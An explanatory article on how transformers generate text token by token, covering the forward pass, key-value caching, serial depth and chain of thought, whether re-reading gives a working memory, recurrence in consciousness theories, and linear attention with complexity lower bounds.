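# Token-by-token generation in transformers: serial computation, re-reading, and whether it is more than autocomplete

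## How does a transformer produce text one token at a time?

A transformer is a type of neural network for processing sequences such as text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and essentially all large language models now use a version of it, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. These models read and write tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A surrounding program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, a procedure called autoregressive generation. Each run through the network's layers is a forward pass. The context is everything the model can use during that pass, which is the user's prompt and whatever the model has already written.

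In symbols, for a prompt $X$ and an output $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the model defines

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid X)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid X, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it, so generating one token at a time does not by itself restrict which texts a model can assign high probability to. Any restriction depends on how well a single pass can compute each of these probabilities.

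### Inside one forward pass

The machine-learning writer Raschka uses the example prompt "Every effort moves you". A tokenizer splits the text into pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with an ID number. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the prompt becomes four IDs. The model then looks up a learned vector for each ID, called its embedding. In the 2017 design, each embedding was a list of 512 numbers.

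The model also needs information about word order, since a word's embedding is the same wherever the word appears. The original solution was to add a second vector that depends only on position. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) writes the starting vector for token $w_i$ as $x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$, the word embedding plus the positional encoding. Newer designs often bring in position information elsewhere. Apple (2025) described a model that uses rotary embeddings in some layers and no positional signal in others. Rotary embeddings rotate the queries and keys (explained next) by an angle that depends on position.

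The four vectors then go up through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part is attention, in which a position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a memory with addresses: keys are the addresses, values are the contents, and a query is a request that may match several addresses to different degrees. With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

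$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V.$$

For a single position $i$ this means

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ scores how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. Softmax exponentiates and normalises the scores, turning them into positive weights that sum to one. If the scaled scores at "you" were 1, 2, 3 and 0 for the four words in order, the weights would be about 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 and 0.03, and the output would consist mostly of the value from "moves". The divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps long vectors from producing huge scores that would put nearly all the weight on one token and stall training. The causal mask $M$ adds minus infinity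 to the score of every later position, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero.

A layer runs several such operations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices (eight in the 2017 model). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a head's basic job as moving information from one position to another. The second part of the layer, the feed-forward sublayer, moves nothing between positions. It applies the same small network to each vector separately:

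$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2.$$

In the 2017 model this expanded each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, zeroed the negative ones and compressed the result back to 512.

Both parts add their output to the vector they received and do not replace it. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. (Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, a step called layer normalisation.)

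The number of layers is the network's depth. The 2017 translator had six in the half that wrote the translation, and GPT-3 has 96. Designers fix this number when they build the model, and it does not grow with the input. A four-word prompt and a novel pass through the same 96 layers. The novel makes each attention operation much larger, but it does not add stages at which the model could build on its intermediate results.

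After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at "you" into one score per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The network makes predictions like this at all four positions, but the program ignores the first three because they are for words already in the prompt.

### Choosing a token and starting again

The network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them, or after the program has discarded all but the top few candidates. The network's pass is a fixed function of its input, and any deliberate randomness enters when the token is picked.

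Suppose the choice falls on a comma. The program appends it, and the next pass receives "Every effort moves you," and predicts what follows the comma. Kolaitis and Sengupta write the loop as a recursion. If $F$ maps a string to its next token and the dot stands for joining strings, then

$$F^0(w)=w,\qquad F^{i}(w)=F^{i-1}(w)\cdot F\big(F^{i-1}(w)\big).$$

The loop stops when the model emits a special end token, or when the text meets a length limit or another stopping rule set by the application. Only the chosen token goes back in at the bottom of the network. If the comma had a probability of 40% and "forward" had 35%, the appended comma doesn't include any information about how close the choice was.

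### Reading in parallel, writing in sequence

All four words of the prompt are there from the start, so the hardware can process them together, layer by layer. Engineers call this phase prefill. Writing, or decoding, cannot work like that, because the input to each pass includes a token that the previous pass had to supply. Training resembles reading: the full text already exists, so a model can make and check its predictions at every position at once. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, traced the slowness of generation to this difference. (Some language models avoid the loop, such as diffusion models, which refine many tokens together. *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) treats them as exceptions to standard practice.)

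Taken literally, the loop looks wasteful, since the second pass would process "Every effort moves you" all over again just to add a comma. The causal mask makes this unnecessary. The vectors at the first four positions depend only on tokens at or before those positions, so appending a comma cannot change them at any layer. The program therefore saves their keys and values in a key-value cache, which later passes consult as a kind of memory. *PrefillShare* (2026) gives the two phases as

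$$(y_1, C_n)=F(X,\varnothing),\qquad (y_t,\Delta C_t)=F(y_{t-1},\,C_{n+t-2}).$$

The first pass takes the whole prompt of $n$ tokens and an empty cache. Each later pass takes one token and the existing cache, and adds that token's keys and values, $\Delta C_t$, to the cache. Re-reading everything at each step therefore computes the same mathematical function as reading one new token and looking up stored vectors for the rest.

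The cache saves arithmetic, but the hardware has to fetch it from memory for every new token. Shazeer timed a small translation model on a batch of 1,024 sentences. Reading took 1.7 microseconds per token and writing took 46. When all the heads shared a single set of keys and values, which made the cache much smaller but left the order of the steps the same, writing fell to 3.8 microseconds per token with a slight loss of quality. Most of the gap between reading and writing therefore came from moving the cache.

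A large model can sometimes produce several tokens in one pass. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) had a small, fast model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check the guesses in parallel, as if they were part of a prompt. Their acceptance rule leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged, and generation ran two to three times faster. Correct guesses save time, but after a wrong one the large model has to resume from the point of the error.

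### Rounding

Cached and uncached generation are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Cached and uncached passes also add the same numbers in different orders, so their results can differ. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared the two methods on three open models solving school mathematics problems, over 32 generated tokens. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two methods chose different tokens about 1% of the time. In 32-bit arithmetic they always chose the same token, so the differences came from limited numerical precision rather than from caching itself.

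Flips are rare, but each one changes the input to every later pass. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, shows the effect at a larger scale. The company sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because the number of requests that the server handled together varied, which changed the order of the additions. When the engineers kept that order constant, all 1,000 responses were identical.

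### Recurrence, serial computation and chain of thought

Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network computes its state $h_t$ from the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and token $t$, so it must take $n$ steps in order to read $n$ tokens. An attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of sequential steps. Vaswani and colleagues presented this as a main advantage because it let them train on many processors at once.

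A computation is serial when each step needs the result of the one before. Simulating the weather hour by hour is serial, at least by any obvious method, whereas brightening every pixel of a photograph is parallel, since no pixel has to wait for another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many real tasks, including physical simulation and sequential decision-making, are inherently serial, and that models built for parallel work must struggle with them. A transformer's depth limits how many serial steps it can perform in one pass, but the steps accumulate across passes because each new token can depend on the one before.

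Chain of thought makes deliberate use of this loop. The model writes intermediate tokens, such as the partial sums in an arithmetic problem, and reads them back before it answers. The mechanism is the same, but the loop runs for longer before the model produces the tokens that count as the answer.

### What training rewards

Everything so far holds for any setting of the network's weights, the numbers in its matrices. Two phases of training do most to shape them. In pretraining, the model sees a huge body of existing text and pays a penalty at each position of

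$$-\log P(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t),$$

where $w_{t+1}$ is the token that really came next. If the text continues with a comma and the model gave the comma a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; at 0.9 it would have been about 0.1. Every position has its own correct answer, and the context always consists of the text as its author wrote it.

Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, trains the model on text it has written itself. The model generates a complete answer token by token, a checker scores it, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more probable. Thinking Machines ran this kind of training on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In its basic form, this training has no correct token for each position, and a single score at the end covers thousands of choices. The trained model still outputs probabilities for the next token,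 but they no longer reflect only how existing texts continue, because training has shifted them towards tokens that tend to lead to a rewarded answer.

### The same loop on a phone

Anyone who keeps tapping the suggested word above a phone's keyboard is running autoregressive generation by hand. Suliman and Leith note in *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) that Google's widely used Gboard keyboard has a model for predicting the next word. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) describes a next-word model small enough for a phone, with one recurrent layer, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1.4 million parameters (adjustable weights).

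Apple moved its keyboard to a transformer in iOS 17. The programmer Jack Cook reverse-engineered the software, and Tsai quotes his findings in *Apple's New Transformer-Powered Predictive Text Model*. The model appears to be a relative of GPT-2, with about 34 million parameters, six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The decoder in the original 2017 transformer, which was built for translation, had the same number of layers and the same vector size.

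The loop runs even on a transformer with no layers. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Since the outer loop is the same in all these systems, any difference between a word suggester and a model that proves theorems must lie in what the layers compute during a pass and what that pass leaves for the next one to use. Each pass leaves a single new token and, in a transformer, a growing store of keys and values.

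## Does re-reading its own text give the model a working memory?

In *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 episode of her podcast Getting2Alpha, Kim asked the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter a listener's question about how large language models had changed his view of human thought. Hofstadter, whose books *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) and *I Am a Strange Loop* trace the human self to a kind of self-reference, replied that the new systems had completely surprised him because they are feed-forward, meaning that signals travel through the network in one direction and never loop back. He "would never have thought that deep thinking could come out" of such a network. He said it made no sense to him, but that this just showed he was naive.

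Gwern posted a transcript titled *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* on the forum LessWrong. One commenter answered that each pass may go one way, but its output is fed back in as input, so the whole system behaves like a recurrent network. The commenter had in mind a 2020 paper on linear attention, a simplified form of attention for which the equivalence is exact. Another agreed that there was a loop but called it narrow, more like writing down your thoughts and rereading them than like the loops between neurons. A third thought the loop was wide, since each pass has access to almost everything the previous one had. A fourth wrote that "being an autoregressive language model is like having a strange form of amnesia", in which you forget everything you had thought with each new word and remember only what you said.

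The commenters disagree mainly about which results of one pass a later pass can use, and the architecture settles most of that. The architecture also bears on whether "memory" is the right word. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes working memory as a store for intermediate results that allows further reasoning with them.

### Up, forward and back down

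Take a model with 32 layers, and suppose something useful appears in the vector at position 5 after layer 10. Layer 11 at position 5 receives it through the residual stream. Layer 11 at every later position can receive it too, through attention. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write this route as

$$h_i^{\ell}\to h_j^{\ell+1}\qquad (i\le j),$$

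where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Any move forward to a later position is also a move up by one layer. So if the useful result appears only after layer 30, later positions can use it in layers 31 and 32 and nowhere else. What layer 32 computes never reaches a later position through attention, because there is no layer above it to do the reading.

The only way back down runs through the written token:

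$$h_i^{L}\to p_i\to x_{i+1}\to h_{i+1}^{0}.$$

Here $p_i$ stands for the next-token probabilities, $x_{i+1}$ for the chosen token and $h_{i+1}^{0}$ for its embedding.

Within the network there are a great many routes. Information that starts at the bottom at one position and ends at the top 100 positions later can make its forward moves at any of the 32 layers, in any combination. The number of combinations is

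$$\binom{131}{31}\approx 10^{30}.$$

The figure counts the ways the network can combine information from different places. Every one of those routes is 32 layers long, so however many there are, the network is still limited to 32 steps that each build on the result of the last.

Writing raises the limit. If the model generates 100 tokens, the first pass can affect the first token, which enters layer 1 of the second pass, and so on, for a longest chain of 100 × 32 = 3,200 layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes generation in the same way, with the intermediate tokens as the links between passes. A recurrent network sits in between when it only reads. As Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out, its paths can move forward without moving up, so 32 recurrent layers reading 100 tokens allow a chain of roughly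 132. (Layers are a crude unit, since each contains several operations. The "opaque serial depth" of their title is a finer measure of how much a model can do between readable points.)

A model reaches the 3,200 ceiling only if each token carries forward what the next pass needs. If an intermediate result stays in the late layers, the model may fail at a question even though it can answer each part separately. For example, to say which river flows through the capital of Hungary, the network has to find Budapest before it can look up the Danube. If "Budapest" emerges too late, too few layers remain for the second step. In an experiment by Biran and colleagues (2024), cited by Tirosh and colleagues, manually copying the late vector back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures on such two-step questions. In those cases, the network had the first answer and the knowledge for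 the second step, but the answer emerged too late for the remaining layers to use it.

### What a wider route down would be worth

Tirosh and colleagues built a model called LIFT that feeds back the chosen token along with the probabilities of its 1,024 most likely next tokens, combined as a weighted average of those tokens' embeddings. If the comma had a probability of 40% and "forward" had 35%, both probabilities shape the input to the next pass. To keep training parallel, they took the fed-back probabilities from another, already trained model.

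In one test, the model is given a starting order of five objects and a series of shuffles, and must name the final order in one token, without writing out intermediate steps. Two-layer transformers managed at most six shuffles and did no better than chance from twelve onwards, even after eight times the standard amount of training. A two-layer LIFT model trained one position at a time solved every length it had trained on, up to 16 shuffles. A second LIFT model, trained in parallel on the first one's states, got 96% right at 32 shuffles and 65% at 64.

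That is a large effect, but the task prevents the ordinary transformer from passing information back to its lower layers by writing text and re-reading it. The gain was smaller in general language modelling. LIFT models of up to a billion parameters beat standard transformers trained on the same amount of text, but sometimes only matched those given the same amount of computation.

### Seventeen bits and a million bits

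The token route is narrow. With a vocabulary of 131,072 ($2^{17}$) tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, and it usually carries less. If the model gave a token a probability of 99%, that token conveys about 0.015 bits to anyone who already knows the model's probabilities.

The key-value cache is far larger. With 32 layers, keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, and 16 bits per number, every token adds

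$$32\times(1{,}024+1{,}024)\times 16 = 1{,}048{,}576\ \text{bits},$$

about 62,000 times as much as the token itself. Some real models store more. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, measured 2.18 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens in the open model LLaMA-2-7B, which comes to over four million bits per token.

So the commenters who called the loop narrow and those who called it wide were describing different routes. The route from the top of the network back to the bottom carries at most 17 bits per step, while the route from each layer to the layers above it at later positions carries around a million.

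It would be a mistake, though, to picture those million bits as a private diary that the model keeps alongside the text. Every key and value is the result of a fixed calculation from the weights and the tokens so far. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts this as

$$h=f_{t,\ell}(\theta, T_{\le t}),$$

where $h$ is the vector at position $t$ and layer $\ell$, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $T_{\le t}$ for the text up to that point. It follows that anything else in the world, such as what the user is really after, can affect $h$ only by way of the text. So the cache adds speed but no information.

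A written token can be useful even if it adds no information. The number 54,173,879 contains no information beyond "7,919 × 6,841", but anyone who needs the product would rather have it than work it out again. Under greedy decoding the whole answer is a function of the prompt, so it adds no information to the prompt either. Writing a token takes a result from the top of the network and makes it available at the bottom, where 32 more layers can work on it. The 17-bit limit still matters, because a result that doesn't fit in one token needs several, and alternatives that the model doesn't write down are hard to carry forward. Tirosh and colleagues report that, in a problem about finding paths through a graph, a model that can feed back many partial paths at once needs as many steps as the graph is wide, while one that follows a single path needs quadratically more.

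### Does the model forget its thoughts after every word?

Each pass reads keys and values from all 32 layers at every earlier position, and these hold intermediate results that never appeared in the text. This is true with or without a cache. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether language models could be conscious, makes a version of the amnesia claim when it says that each pass "communicates with the subsequent iteration only by producing a single word", which is false as a description of the mechanism. A transformer rereading its text gets back the words, like a person with amnesia rereading their notes, but it also gets back the intermediate results that went with them, each at the layer where it first arose.

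The architecture allows this, but trained models may not make use of it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether they do by tampering with the cache of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. While the model built the cache for the first turn of a conversation, the researchers added a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the network's internal state towards some concept. They then removed the vector and, in a later turn, tested whether the model could detect the injection. The wording of the first turn was fixed, so the text held no trace of the concept, and any sign of it had to come through the stored keys and values. The model could detect the injection, so it must have used information in the cache that wasn't in the text. However, the ability was weak enough that tests which look only at sampled answers can miss it, and an artificial push is not an ordinary intermediate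 result.

The model does have something close to amnesia when the text itself disappears, as the game of hangman shows. The host thinks of a word and must respond consistently to the player's letter guesses without giving the word away. Many chat models can pick a word in the hidden reasoning they write before replying, but Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning after each turn. The keys and values computed from it are lost too. By the next guess, the model no longer has the word but must answer as if it did. The paper records this failure in Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT running GPT-5.1.

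To measure it, they let a game run for some turns, then split the conversation into several copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted all the clues so far. A model with a settled word should confirm that word and reject the rest. Models that saw only the public conversation failed regardless of size, as did four add-on memory systems that store and retrieve facts from past dialogue. The same problem appeared when the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. Keeping all the hidden reasoning in the prompt is enough in principle to fix this, and a short private notepad, put back into the prompt at every turn, also restored consistency.

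Baldelli and colleagues back this up with a proof. Suppose the public transcript fits both "planet" and "basket", and the player guesses P. A host thinking of "planet" must say yes, and a host thinking of "basket" must say no. But a model that sees only the transcript has the same probabilities of answering yes or no in both cases, so it can't be right in both. The proof holds only if the same transcript could have gone with either word. It wouldn't apply to a model that always settled on "planet" after that exact opening, because every later pass could work out the word again from the text. So a transformer could hold a secret that it never wrote down, provided that the secret follows from what is written. The models in these tests did not do this reliably. A word chosen at random is lost unless it stays in some text that the model can reread, because nothing in the public text determines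 it.

The text is a working memory by Korbak and colleagues' definition, because it holds intermediate results that later passes use in reasoning. Unlike a person, though, the model can only add to this memory, not change what is already there. It has to correct a mistake by writing the correction further down, which works only if later passes give the correction more weight than the original.

### A recurrent network whose state grows

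Oren and colleagues go further than the LessWrong commenter and define transformers as a type of recurrent network. They replace the state vector of an ordinary recurrent network with a matrix $H_t^l$ that has $g(t)$ rows, so that layer $l$ turns the token's vector $x_t^l$ and the old matrix into a new vector and a new matrix:

$$x_t^{l+1},\,H_t^l=f^l\big(x_t^l,\,H_{t-1}^l\big).$$

If $g(t)=1$, this is the familiar recurrent network. If $g(t)=t$, there is one row per token so far, and a transformer fits the equation with its keys and values as the state, $H_t^l=(K_t^l,V_t^l)$. Each step adds a row:

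$$K_t^l=\begin{pmatrix}K_{t-1}^l\\ k_t^l\end{pmatrix},\qquad V_t^l=\begin{pmatrix}V_{t-1}^l\\ v_t^l\end{pmatrix}.$$

The commenter was right that a transformer is a recurrent network, but its longest chain of computation without writing is still 32 because of how its state is updated. In an ordinary recurrent network, the new state at a layer is computed from the old state at that same layer, so a thousand tokens can mean a thousand updates, each building on the last. In a transformer, each token adds to the state, but the new row $k_t^l$ depends on the layers below and not on the older rows at layer $l$, which stay unchanged. The recurrence that lengthens the chain of computation therefore comes entirely from the written tokens.

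The equation also suggests testing how well a model works with a capped number of rows. Oren and colleagues did this with models trained on contexts of 4,096 tokens. Once the state reached its cap, their method dropped the token receiving the least attention at each step. On whole books, the models predicted the next word almost as well with an eighth of the full state. Summarising in answer to a question took between an eighth and a quarter. Finding specific details in scientific papers took half, which makes sense because nobody can know in advance which detail will be needed. The method kept more than just the most recent rows. The first token mattered, and so did some unlikely ones, such as possessive endings. These models, at least, had far more memory than they needed for most of what they were writing.

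### Recurrence in theories of consciousness

Some people raise Hofstadter's point as an objection to machine consciousness. Neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory ties conscious experience to feedback loops within the brain's sensory systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that, under this theory, a purely feed-forward network would remain unconscious however intelligent it became. The theory is therefore compatible with such a network reasoning well, which is what surprised Hofstadter.

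In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) counted the lack of recurrent processing among the strongest objections to consciousness in language models. He thought it reasonable to give at least a one-in-three chance that consciousness requires such processing. He replied that language models have a limited recurrence, because their outputs come back as inputs, and that some forms of consciousness may not need memory. He also pointed out that recurrent language models exist, so the objection applies to a design that engineers can change.

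The strength of the first reply depends on what a theory means by recurrence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) finds no genuine recurrence within a pass, because an attention head can only send information to the layers above it. If a theory requires only that earlier outputs shape later processing, the model's re-reading of its own text may be enough. Lamme's theory requires feedback between the stages of perception, and feeding back one token per pass is a poor match for that. Re-reading helps even less under integrated information theory, where consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* points out that, on this theory, a calculator would not be conscious even if it perfectly simulated a conscious brain.

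It is less clear whether transformers satisfy global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace of limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised processes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers the residual stream a weak candidate for this workspace, since it is not a clear bottleneck and sends nothing back to the parts that wrote to it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic identify a better candidate, a small set of internal representations that a model can report on, keep active when told to, and use in many kinds of reasoning. When they suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether this involves experience, and they note that the broadcast runs through recurrent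 loops in the brain but happens within a single feed-forward pass in the model.

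## In what sense is attention a recurrent network?

The LessWrong commenter who called transformers recurrent was thinking of a result proved in *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020). Linear attention drops the exponential from the attention formula, which lets a layer compute its outputs exactly while carrying only a fixed-size state from token to token.

### Regrouping a sum

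Softmax is only one way to set the weights in attention. With any function sim that scores how similar a query is to a key, the output at position $t$ is

$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{j\le t}\mathrm{sim}(q_t,k_j)\,v_j}{\sum_{j\le t}\mathrm{sim}(q_t,k_j)}.$$

Ordinary attention uses $\exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$. Katharopoulos and colleagues use $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ turns each vector into another vector, called its features. The query then contributes the same factor, $\phi(q_t)$, to every term of both sums, so it can move outside:

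$$o_t=\frac{\Big(\sum_{j\le t}\phi(k_j)v_j^{\top}\Big)^{\top}\phi(q_t)}{\Big(\sum_{j\le t}\phi(k_j)\Big)\cdot\phi(q_t)}.$$

What remains inside the brackets does not involve the query at all. Call the upper sum $S_t$ and the lower one $z_t$. Each differs from its predecessor by a single term:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)v_t^{\top},\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t),\qquad o_t=\frac{S_t^{\top}\phi(q_t)}{z_t\cdot\phi(q_t)}.$$

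These are the equations of a recurrent network. The state $S_t$ is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per entry of a value vector. The normaliser $z_t$ makes the weights sum to one. Both stay the same size however many tokens the model processes.

For an example, let $\phi$ leave vectors as they are, so that similarity is just the dot product. Three tokens have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the values 2, 5 and 1, and the query is (1, 0). The dot products are 1, 0 and 1, so the attention formula gives

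$$\frac{1\cdot 2+0\cdot 5+1\cdot 1}{1+0+1}=1.5.$$

The recurrent version reads the tokens one by one and ignores the query until the end:

| Token just read | State $S$ | Normaliser $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| key (1, 0), value 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| key (0, 1), value 5 | (2, 5) | (1, 1) |
| key (1, 1), value 1 | (3, 6) | (2, 2) |

The query (1, 0) picks out the first entry of each, and 3 divided by 2 is again 1.5.

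Plain dot products can be negative, so they don't work as attention weights. In their experiments, Katharopoulos and colleagues therefore used a $\phi$ that replaces each positive entry $x$ with $x+1$ and each negative one with $e^x$. Their models trained in parallel like a transformer and generated text position by position like a recurrent network. They generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than softmax attention, with similar quality on images and speech recognition.

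### The output loop and the exponential

This recurrence runs from position to position within one layer, and it occurs even when the model is only processing a prompt. The commenter's argument from the output loop is right but doesn't need this theorem, because that loop exists whatever kind of attention a model uses.

The theorem also does not give ordinary softmax attention a fixed-size state. To see why, take queries and keys that are single numbers and leave out the divisor. The exponential is an endless sum,

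$$e^{qk}=1+qk+\frac{(qk)^2}{2!}+\frac{(qk)^3}{3!}+\cdots,$$

and it splits into $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$ only if $\phi(x)=(1,\;x,\;x^2/\sqrt{2!},\;x^3/\sqrt{3!},\dots)$ goes on for ever. The state would need infinitely many rows. Katharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this: their equations cover softmax in theory, but nobody could run them.

No finite set of features can reproduce the similarities exactly for every text. Suppose the queries are 0 and 1, the keys are also 0 and 1, and the similarity between a query $q$ and a key $k$ is $e^{qk}$. The similarities for the first query are 1 and 1, and those for the second are 1 and $e$. With only one feature, the second pair would have to be a multiple of the first, and it isn't. In the same way, $n$ different queries and $n$ different keys need $n$ features, so an exact state has to grow with the text, as the key-value cache does.

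Truncating the series to its second-degree terms takes about $d_k^2$ features, which is 16,384 for keys of 128 numbers, and saves work only when the context is longer than that many tokens. The truncated series is accurate only when the scores are small, but attention needs large scores to pick one token out of thousands.

### Could a different algorithm do it?

Several proofs, each relying on an unproven assumption, show that no method can approximate softmax attention in much less than the $n^2$ steps it takes to compare $n$ queries with $n$ keys. A recurrent layer with a fixed-size state takes time proportional to $n$, so under the same assumptions it can't approximate softmax attention.

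*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) starts from the closest pair problem, which is to find two very similar vectors, one from each of two sets of binary vectors. The proof turns one set into queries and the other into keys, so that the closest pairs get the largest attention scores. With suitable values, the output shows how much attention went to the real keys. A fast algorithm for attention, even one with a relative error of 99%, would therefore give a fast way to find close pairs. The proof needs keys whose length grows with $\log n$ and entries that grow with $\sqrt{\log n}$. Alman and Song (2023) had found a near-linear algorithm for smaller entries, which works because a short list of features is then accurate enough.

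Most of these proofs assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). It is about $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most $k$ variables. According to SETH, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted SETH in October 2026. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that their algorithms take time $2^{o(n)}$ for every fixed $k$.

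Whether the attention results survive depends on the problem used to connect SETH to attention. This is typically the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether two sets of $n$ binary vectors contain a pair, one from each set, with no position where both have a 1. *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) gives the usual form of the conjecture, which is that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a constant $c$ such that no algorithm solves the problem in time $O(n^{2-\varepsilon})$ for vectors of length $c\log n$. The old argument was that a fast algorithm for attention would give one for orthogonal vectors, which would give one for $k$-SAT, contradicting SETH. Only the appeal to SETH has failed. A fast algorithm for $k$-SAT does not yield one for orthogonal vectors, because the reduction runs the other way, and Lance Fortnow points out in Computational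 Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

In *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, Huang and Chen (2026) trace two of the SETH-based results, by Alman and Song and by Gupta and colleagues (2026), back to the orthogonal vectors conjecture, and base a bound of their own directly on it. *Poly-attention* (2026) studies forms of attention that compare three or more tokens at once. It uses a different assumption for each of three types, and two of these assumptions concern Max-$k$-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible.

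| Proof | Assumption it named | Position after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alman and Song; Gupta and colleagues | SETH | Hold if the orthogonal vectors conjecture does |
| *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* | SETH | Holds if closest pair is hard, which follows from the same conjecture |
| Huang and Chen | Orthogonal vectors | Unaffected |
| *Poly-attention*, first type | SETH | Needs a new basis, probably a version of the conjecture for $k$ vectors |
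| *Poly-attention*, second type | Max-$k$-SAT | Has lost its basis |
| *Poly-attention*, third type | Max-2-SAT | Apparently unaffected |

The loss in the second *Poly-attention* case comes from a different refutation. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) presents an algorithm, produced almost entirely by AI, that beats exhaustive search on Max-$k$-SAT for every fixed $k\ge3$.

Nobody appears to have refuted the orthogonal vectors conjecture, but there is less reason to believe it than before. SETH implied it, as did the Hyperclique Hypothesis for longer vectors, and Fischer refuted that hypothesis too. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the conjecture's consequences from a newer satisfiability hypothesis, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* proves a bound without any hypothesis, but only for constant-depth circuits. People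 used to trust such conjectures because decades of effort had failed to refute them, but that is weaker evidence now that several old ones have been refuted within weeks in late 2026.

None of this makes any existing model faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Huang and Chen have a faster algorithm for attention, but it helps mainly when keys are very short. It takes near-linear time for keys of two or three numbers, about $n^{4/3}$ for four or five, and about $n^{1.97}$ for 128. On a million tokens, that last exponent would save about a third of the work, before counting the omitted constant and logarithmic factors.

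### Better ways to update the state

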